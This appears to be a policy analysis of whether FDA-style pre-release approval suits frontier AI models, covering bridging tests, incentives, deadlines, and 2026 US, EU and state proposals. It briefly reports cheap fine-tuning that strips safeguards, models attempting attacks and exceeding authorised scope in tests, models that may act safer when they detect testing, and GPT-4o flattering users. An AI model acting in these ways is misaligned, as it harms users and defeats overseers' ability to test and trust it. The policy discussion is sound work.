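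Because a developer may have thousands of customers fine-tuning their own versions of a model, a regulator would have to approve the fine-tuning process rather than each version. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to undo many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. They also found that training on harmless examples could weaken the safeguards somewhat. Screening customers' data for dangerous content is therefore not enough, and the developer also has to test each fine-tuned model. It can't do this if it has published the weights, because people can then fine-tune the model without going through the developer.

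Regulators should review the evidence again for each new model, even when the developer presents it as a modest upgrade. In AISI's supply-chain tests, the rate of attempted attacks fell from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5 but rose from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, so regulators can't assume that each version will be at least as safe as the last.

### What a bridging test can show

A regulator can reopen the evidence on a product without requiring every test to be repeated. In medicine, a bridging study is a smaller study that lets a regulator apply existing evidence to a new situation. Generic drugs are approved on a similar basis. The company usually gives its version and the original to a few dozen healthy volunteers and compares the amounts that reach the blood. The FDA generally requires the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two averages to lie between 80% and 125%. The company doesn't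 have to repeat the effectiveness trials, because the same molecule at the same concentration should have the same effect, even if nobody knows how it works.

A retrained AI model is more like a new molecule. Its developer can still run the old and new versions on the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, but should compare the results on each task as well as the averages. If both versions succeed on 900 of 1,000 tasks, the new one might fail on the same 100 as the old one, or on 100 that the old one could do. In the second case, a customer who relied on the old version for those 100 tasks could no longer use the product for them.

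Bridging tests work best for fairly common failures. If the old version attempts an unauthorised action in 1% of scenarios, and the new one is really no worse, the developer needs about 1,600 independent scenarios to have a 90% chance of ruling out a rate of 2%. If the old rate is one in 100,000, ruling out a doubling takes about 1.6 million scenarios. The comparison also provides little evidence about abilities that only the new model has, because the old tests weren't designed to find them. If the new model is better at recognising when it is being tested, it may also look safer than it is.

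Developers can also run a randomised trial of an update, giving the new version to a randomly chosen share of users while the rest keep the old one. OpenAI did this with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and most of OpenAI's other tests looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update and began to reverse it three days later because the model had started flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulsive plans. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically measured flattery, and the trial measured users' approval, which flattery tends to increase.

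## Who may refuse a release

Nobody outside OpenAI had the power to stop the GPT-4o update, whereas FDA can refuse to approve a new medicine. That power also leads to more evidence, because companies would run far fewer trials if they could sell medicines without them.

### Why companies pay for trials

Suppose a company expects to earn $1 billion from a drug, and a trial would cost $100 million. If the company can sell the drug anyway, it has a good reason to skip the trial, since a bad result could ruin sales it would otherwise have made. If it can sell only after a positive trial, the trial is worth running whenever

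chance of passing × value of sales > cost of the trial,

which here means whenever the chance of passing is above 10%.

The rule also makes use of company knowledge that the regulator lacks. A company that thinks its drug has a 5% chance of passing will drop it, so FDA never has to review it. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the US market, and companies themselves abandon most of the others.

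The 1962 law allows a rough before-and-after comparison. From 1938 until then, companies had to show only that a drug was safe. FDA later had the drugs from that period reviewed for effectiveness, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of the 3,443 products reviewed, about 30%, not effective. Dietary supplements, which US companies can still sell without FDA's approval, are a present-day comparison. People had been buying glucosamine and chondroitin for years before the US government paid for a large trial of them in 1,583 patients with arthritic knees. Overall, the supplements did no better than placebo.

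With AI models, the screening effect would probably be weaker. If a developer expects $10 billion from a model and the required tests cost $100 million, submitting it is worthwhile whenever the chance of passing is above 1%. A regulator should therefore expect some bad applications. A refusal that delayed the release by several months would deter developers more than the price of the tests.

### Carpenter and Ezell on approval regulation

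Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell asked in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) whether this system would suit frontier models. They define approval regulation as a required minimum of experimentation combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. A rule that made developers test their models but let them release any model regardless of the results would not qualify, nor would a licence that any company could get by filling in a form.

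They conclude that a simple copy of FDA's system would fit frontier AI badly, and they give four main reasons.

One difficulty is defining the product. A drug company applies to sell a particular molecule at a particular dose for a particular disease. With AI, the regulated product could be the trained model, the model with its safeguards and tools, or an application that another company builds on it. Lawmakers also have to decide which models to cover, and they often set a threshold for the amount of computing used in training. California's is 10²⁶ operations. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computing a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model in two years with an eighth of the computing, and the new model would fall outside the law.

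The second problem is deep uncertainty about harm, which economists call Knightian uncertainty after Frank Knight. In Knight's terms, a gambler at a roulette wheel faces risk because he knows the odds, while someone who doesn't know the odds, or even all the possible outcomes, faces uncertainty. FDA reviewers are somewhere in between, with thousands of earlier drugs to learn from.

In a hypothetical licensing decision, the same reasoning as for pausing a product implies that a regulator should approve a model if its benefit *B* is greater than *p* × *H*, the probability of a catastrophe times the damage it would do.

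Suppose *B* is $200 million and *H* is $100 billion, so the break-even probability is one in 500. If experts can say only that *p* lies between one in 10,000 and one in 100, the expected damage is between $10 million and $1 billion, and the regulator can't use the rule to decide. Testing helps only if it can show whether *p* is above or below one in 500, and no existing test can do this reliably for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

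Carpenter and Ezell's third concern is that risks from AI may spread. A bad drug mostly hurts the people who take it. Antibiotic resistance is a good example of a medical harm that does spread, and FDA has not handled it very well. In the mid-1990s the agency approved antibiotics called fluoroquinolones for poultry. Bacteria in the birds became resistant and infected people. FDA proposed to withdraw the last of these approvals in 2000, and the withdrawal took effect in 2005. A trial in chickens could show that the drug cured chickens, but the harm came from its use across a whole industry. An AI model that attacks outside systems during a test is worse in this respect, because the harm can spread before anyone applies for approval.

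Finally, one company may train an AI model, another may fine-tune it, and a third may connect it to a hospital's records. FDA deals with one applicant, who is responsible for the drug. An AI regulator would have to decide which company is the applicant, and what to do if each company's part is acceptable but the combination is not.

### Where approval might work

Carpenter and Ezell don't reject approval regulation for AI. They think governments could overcome some of the problems by learning from other kinds of AI regulation and from better testing methods. The FDA's powers also grew step by step, from the 1906 act to the 1962 law.

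If their four problems are the right ones, approval should work best where all four are mild. The regulator would be judging a model that its developer hosts with stated safeguards. It would look for a specific harm, such as help with a known kind of weapon, using a test that has already detected that ability in another model. One company would be responsible for the whole. Such cases cover only part of what people fear from frontier AI, but they include some of the worst harms.

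The AI Now Institute doubts that pre-release testing can cover all the harms of a general-purpose model, but it still thinks AI policymakers can learn much from FDA. It argues that the most valuable lesson is how to design regulation that produces information, since outsiders know so little about how companies build and use AI. It also stresses that FDA makes companies prove a benefit, while AI policymakers often take benefits for granted and argue only about the risks.

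Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop go further in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023). They want a regulator to oversee foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products, as well as particular applications. Developers would have to pass approval gates at several points in a model's life, with the burden of proof on them. They would also fund the regulator through fees, as drug companies do. Several gates would work better against spreading risks than a single check at the point of sale, provided that the first gate comes before the model has access to anything it could damage.

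### Lives lost to late approval

The most serious objection to approval regulation is that waiting kills people. In *Free to Choose* (1980), Milton and Rose Friedman used beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart, as an example. They quoted the pharmacologist William Wardell's estimate that giving these drugs to heart attack survivors could save about 10,000 lives a year in the United States. Critics of the FDA have repeated versions of this example since.

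The dates weaken the example. When the Friedmans wrote, the largest favourable trial had used practolol, a beta-blocker that turned out to damage patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen. Its maker had already largely withdrawn it in Britain. The first clear result with a safer drug came in April 1981, when Norwegian researchers reported a trial of timolol in 1,884 heart attack survivors. In that trial, 98 patients on timolol died, compared with 152 on placebo, so the drug prevented about one death for every 17 patients treated. FDA approved timolol for this use late that year.

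If the drug saved 10,000 lives a year, a delay of about eight months would have led to about 6,700 more deaths. Even that estimate is probably too high, because another beta-blocker, propranolol, had been on the US market since the 1960s and doctors could prescribe it. Most of patients' wait was for someone to finish a convincing trial.

There is better evidence for the general point that regulators can be too slow. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees, which the agency used to hire reviewers and speed up its decisions. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster reviews saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They put the extreme upper limit on the harm at 56,000 years of life lost, based on the drugs that the FDA approved under the new system and later withdrew for safety. Officials also have a reason to be too slow. When they approve a bad drug,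 the victims can be identified and Congress holds hearings, but patients who died because a good drug came late can rarely be identified.

How much this objection matters for frontier AI depends on what people would go without during a delay. Most could keep using the previous model while they waited. The loss would be larger if new models were making medical discoveries that the old ones couldn't, and a regulator could reasonably let researchers in such fields use a new model early.

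### Cost, large companies and foreign rivals

Requiring approval can also reduce the number of new products. Sam Peltzman (1973) found that the number of new drugs reaching the US market each year fell by more than half after the 1962 law. He concluded that the law did patients more harm than good. But his count includes useless drugs, and the later review of older medicines suggests there had been many. New drugs also became scarcer in other countries around that time, so the law probably wasn't the only cause.

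The cost of a review falls hardest on small companies. A $20 million review takes 0.1% of revenue at a company with sales of $20 billion, and 40% at one with sales of $50 million. Lacy Glenn Thomas (1990) found that the stricter drug rules considerably reduced the research productivity of smaller US companies, while the largest gained enough sales from weaker competition to offset their own losses. In a paper she co-wrote, Miranda Bogen, chief technologist at the Center for Democracy & Technology, warns of such "regulatory moats" in AI, according to Broadband Breakfast (2026). OpenAI supports one of the bills now before Congress, which is a reason to look carefully at who would benefit, but not by itself a reason to oppose the bill.

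Lawmakers can reduce this problem by covering only the most capable models, which few small companies can afford to train. An AI regulator could also waive the fee for a small company's first application, as FDA does.

Foreign competition is harder to deal with. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, said "other adversaries" would continue to advance the technology if the United States slowed down. Foreign companies can be required to get a licence before selling, as they are for medicines, but anyone can still download a foreign model whose weights are public.

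The size of the loss depends on the length of the review. Anthropic expected other developers to match its Mythos model within 6 to 12 months. A 30-day review would use up between a twelfth and a sixth of that lead, while a ten-month review could use up all of it. A short review therefore seems acceptable, especially if the developer can continue its research in the meantime. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that Senator Adam Schiff sees competition as a reason to regulate. He argues that voluntary restraint won't last because companies that put safety first risk falling behind. He is right about rivals under the same government, but a US law does not restrain a developer in China.

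### Who would do the reviewing

A power to refuse is of little use if the people who hold it can't tell a good application from a bad one. Governments pay less than AI developers do, and developers know their own models best. The UK's AISI shows that a government can hire capable testers, but it mostly relies on developers for access to their models.

Some US proposals would therefore have private organisations do the testing. The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how delegation can go wrong. The US Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the work to Boeing's own employees. Boeing made a flight-control system more powerful during development, and the officials responsible did not fully understand the change. The system contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. An outside verifier is more independent than an employee, but if developers choose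 and pay their verifiers, a strict one may lose business to a lenient one.

According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testers also lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Bogen objects that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Even an expert, honest tester may achieve nothing if the developer is free to ignore the findings.

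### What a deadline does

Complaints about slow reviews usually lead to deadlines. FDA promised to meet target dates in return for the fees it began to collect in 1992. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the targets are now generally ten months for an ordinary application and six for an urgent one, counted from the end of a 60-day filing period. The drug stays off the market until FDA approves it, even if the agency misses the date.

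Deadlines can lead to hurried decisions. Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) compared drugs that FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with those it approved at other times. The odds of a later safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). FDA staff disputed some of the data, and the interval is very wide because withdrawals are rare. Still, an agency facing a deadline will probably sometimes approve a product it would otherwise have questioned for longer.

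The rule for what happens when a review deadline passes matters even more. Under the 1938 act, a drug application was approved automatically unless FDA objected within 60 days. Frances Kelsey could hold up thalidomide only because each finding that the application was incomplete restarted the 60 days. A less stubborn reviewer might have let it through. Automatic approval is most dangerous for products that are hard to assess, because their reviews are the most likely to run late.

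If the product instead stays off the market until the regulator decides, the regulator can delay it indefinitely by doing nothing. As a compromise, the regulator could extend the review once, giving written reasons. If it still hasn't decided when the extension ends, the developer could make a limited release to vetted users. The review period should start only when the developer has submitted everything required, so that withholding information brings no advantage.

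### The US position in 2026

The US government moved towards mandatory approval and then away from it. Kevin Hassett made his comparison with FDA drugs in May, but the order President Trump signed on 2 June only told agencies to set up a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order stated that this did not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

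CNA's *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules* describes the tests under the order as mainly about cybersecurity. Thirty days is enough for such tests. AISI's simulated attacks, for example, take hours each and can run at the same time. But thirty days is too short for an eight-week laboratory trial like that of Hong and colleagues.

Ten days after the order, the government made Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes this as an export licence requirement, imposed after researchers found ways around the models' safeguards. If that is right, the government began using one kind of licensing soon after disclaiming another. Export law is a poor substitute for an approval process because it is designed to control what foreigners can get, and an American with the same model could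 do the same damage. Anthropic also could not know what evidence would have satisfied the government, because it had no details of the government's concern.

In September six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists internal controls, a team to check them, and outside audits among its terms. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the companies agreed on some dates on 3 December. Each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of December, and an independent board committee should meet to review compliance by the end of January 2027. These steps could produce useful information, but they don't let anyone outside a company stop a release.

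Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, called in October for FDA-style approval of AI models. By then, several members of Congress were working on bills that would be a step towards such a system.

### The bills in Congress

The proposals differ most in what happens if the government does nothing.

| Proposal | Who reviews the model | What the developer must provide | If the government does nothing | Who can block |
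|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency (NSA) | The model, and details of its training, safety tests and planned release | The developer may release it once the review period ends | The NSA, through recommendations that the developer must generally carry out |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Licensed private verifiers | Risk plans, public information and incident reports | The release goes ahead | The government, once a catastrophe is imminent |
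| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verifiers | More incident reports, and audits of AI systems that help build new models | The release goes ahead | The government, if a model is dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | A model for evaluation before release | No release | The government, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Access before internal or outside use | The model must still meet federal standards | The Commerce Secretary |
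| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody before release | The ability to shut a system down | The system stays in use | The Department of Homeland Security, after a serious incident |

The American AI Security Act has the clearest timetable. Gottheimer announced it in September and introduced it on 10 November with a Republican, Mike Lawler. The NSA would have 30 days to check a model for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could extend the review once by 30 more days. The narrow scope is sensible, and the NSA has expertise in at least the cyber part. But the bill has the same weakness as the 1938 drug act, because a developer may release the model if the NSA doesn't finish in time. It also covers only release and substantial changes, so it would not have stopped the attacks that models carried out during tests.

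The FRONTIER Act began as a bill from Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Its main idea is a market in verification, in which the government would license competing verifiers and could revoke the licence of one whose work proved unreliable, according to Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this approach. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make a company fix known gaps early, instead of acting only when a catastrophe is imminent. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the July text, similarly objects that the government would see many warning signs, because three of the four kinds of incident that developers would have to report involve no actual harm, but could act only on large events.

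The July version would also have replaced state safety laws with federal ones. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan's revised version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, and Obernolte has not signed on to it.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the revised bill with two newer ones in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to the FDA's system, because a developer could not release an advanced model without approval. They think the act would in effect make the Trump administration's current approach official. Their view of that approach fairly describes what happened to Anthropic in June, but not what the order says.

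Hashim and his co-authors consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government staff would test models inside the companies before the companies used them internally. This would close the most important gap for models that cause harm in testing. The draft would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, and require people to oversee AI systems that do AI research. FDA has no comparable power, because drugs can't help develop new drugs.

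Under the SAFE draft, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the draft's other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Developers would probably release several generations of models in that time. Some delay is hard to avoid because the government must first hire evaluators and write standards.

The AI Kill Switch Act applies after release. *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026) describes it as requiring certain developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. This is a useful backstop, but the Act does not require anyone to produce evidence before release.

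Senators have also been negotiating a bill. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a September draft would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. It makes sense to combine a duty of care, which lets courts penalise carelessness after the fact, with a power to block, which can prevent the harm. But overriding state laws would give up a lot if the federal government then didn't use that power.

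Anthropic and Microsoft have also proposed outside evaluation along the lines of the FRONTIER Act. Developers unsurprisingly prefer evaluators to licences, since an evaluator's report leaves the release decision with the developer.

By early December, none of these proposals had become law, and any bill still pending when this Congress ends in January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats won both chambers in November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in safety rules for frontier models but says that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Trump has repeatedly opposed more AI regulation, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

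### Powers in Europe and the states

Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer tests its own model and may put it on the market without prior approval, but the European Commission can block it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model itself, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

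This is closer to FDA's power over drugs already on sale than to its power over new ones. The Commission has to find the problem and justify acting while customers are already using the model. The threat of a recall may still lead developers to test more carefully, particularly if the Commission shows early that it will use the power.

US states have mostly settled for disclosure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the frontier-model laws passed by California, New York and Illinois, all of which cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois also requires audits. An audit can reveal that a developer isn't following its own safety framework, and the fear of a bad report gives the developer some reason to comply. But if the framework is too weak, a developer can pass the audit and release a dangerous model.

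### When a developer refuses its own model

So far, the clearest refusal to release a frontier model for safety reasons came from its developer. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

OpenAI gave up a planned product, GPT-6.1, because of a test result, as drug companies do when a trial fails. This suggests that commercial pressure doesn't always decide whether a product is released. But FDA would refuse to approve the drug if a company ignored the failed trial, whereas OpenAI could have released the model. The earlier GPT-6 Astra also remained on sale even though it attempted attacks in AISI's simulations. Outsiders can't easily tell how much worse GPT-6.1 was, or what result would have been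 good enough for release.

A developer's own judgement is also likely to be too lenient, even if it is honest, because other people bear most of the harm. Let *V* be what the developer would earn from a release and *s* the share of any damage that it would have to pay for. A developer that looks only at its own finances will release the model if

*V* > *s* × *p* × *H*.

Suppose *V* is $1 billion and *H* is again $100 billion. If the developer had to pay for all the damage, it would hold the model back whenever the probability of catastrophe was above 1%. If it expected to pay for only a tenth of it, it would release the model at any probability up to 10%.

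The SAFE draft would raise *s* by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. That would bring a developer's decision closer to the one a regulator would make. Liability can't close the gap for the largest harms, because a company can't pay out more than it has, however large the damage.
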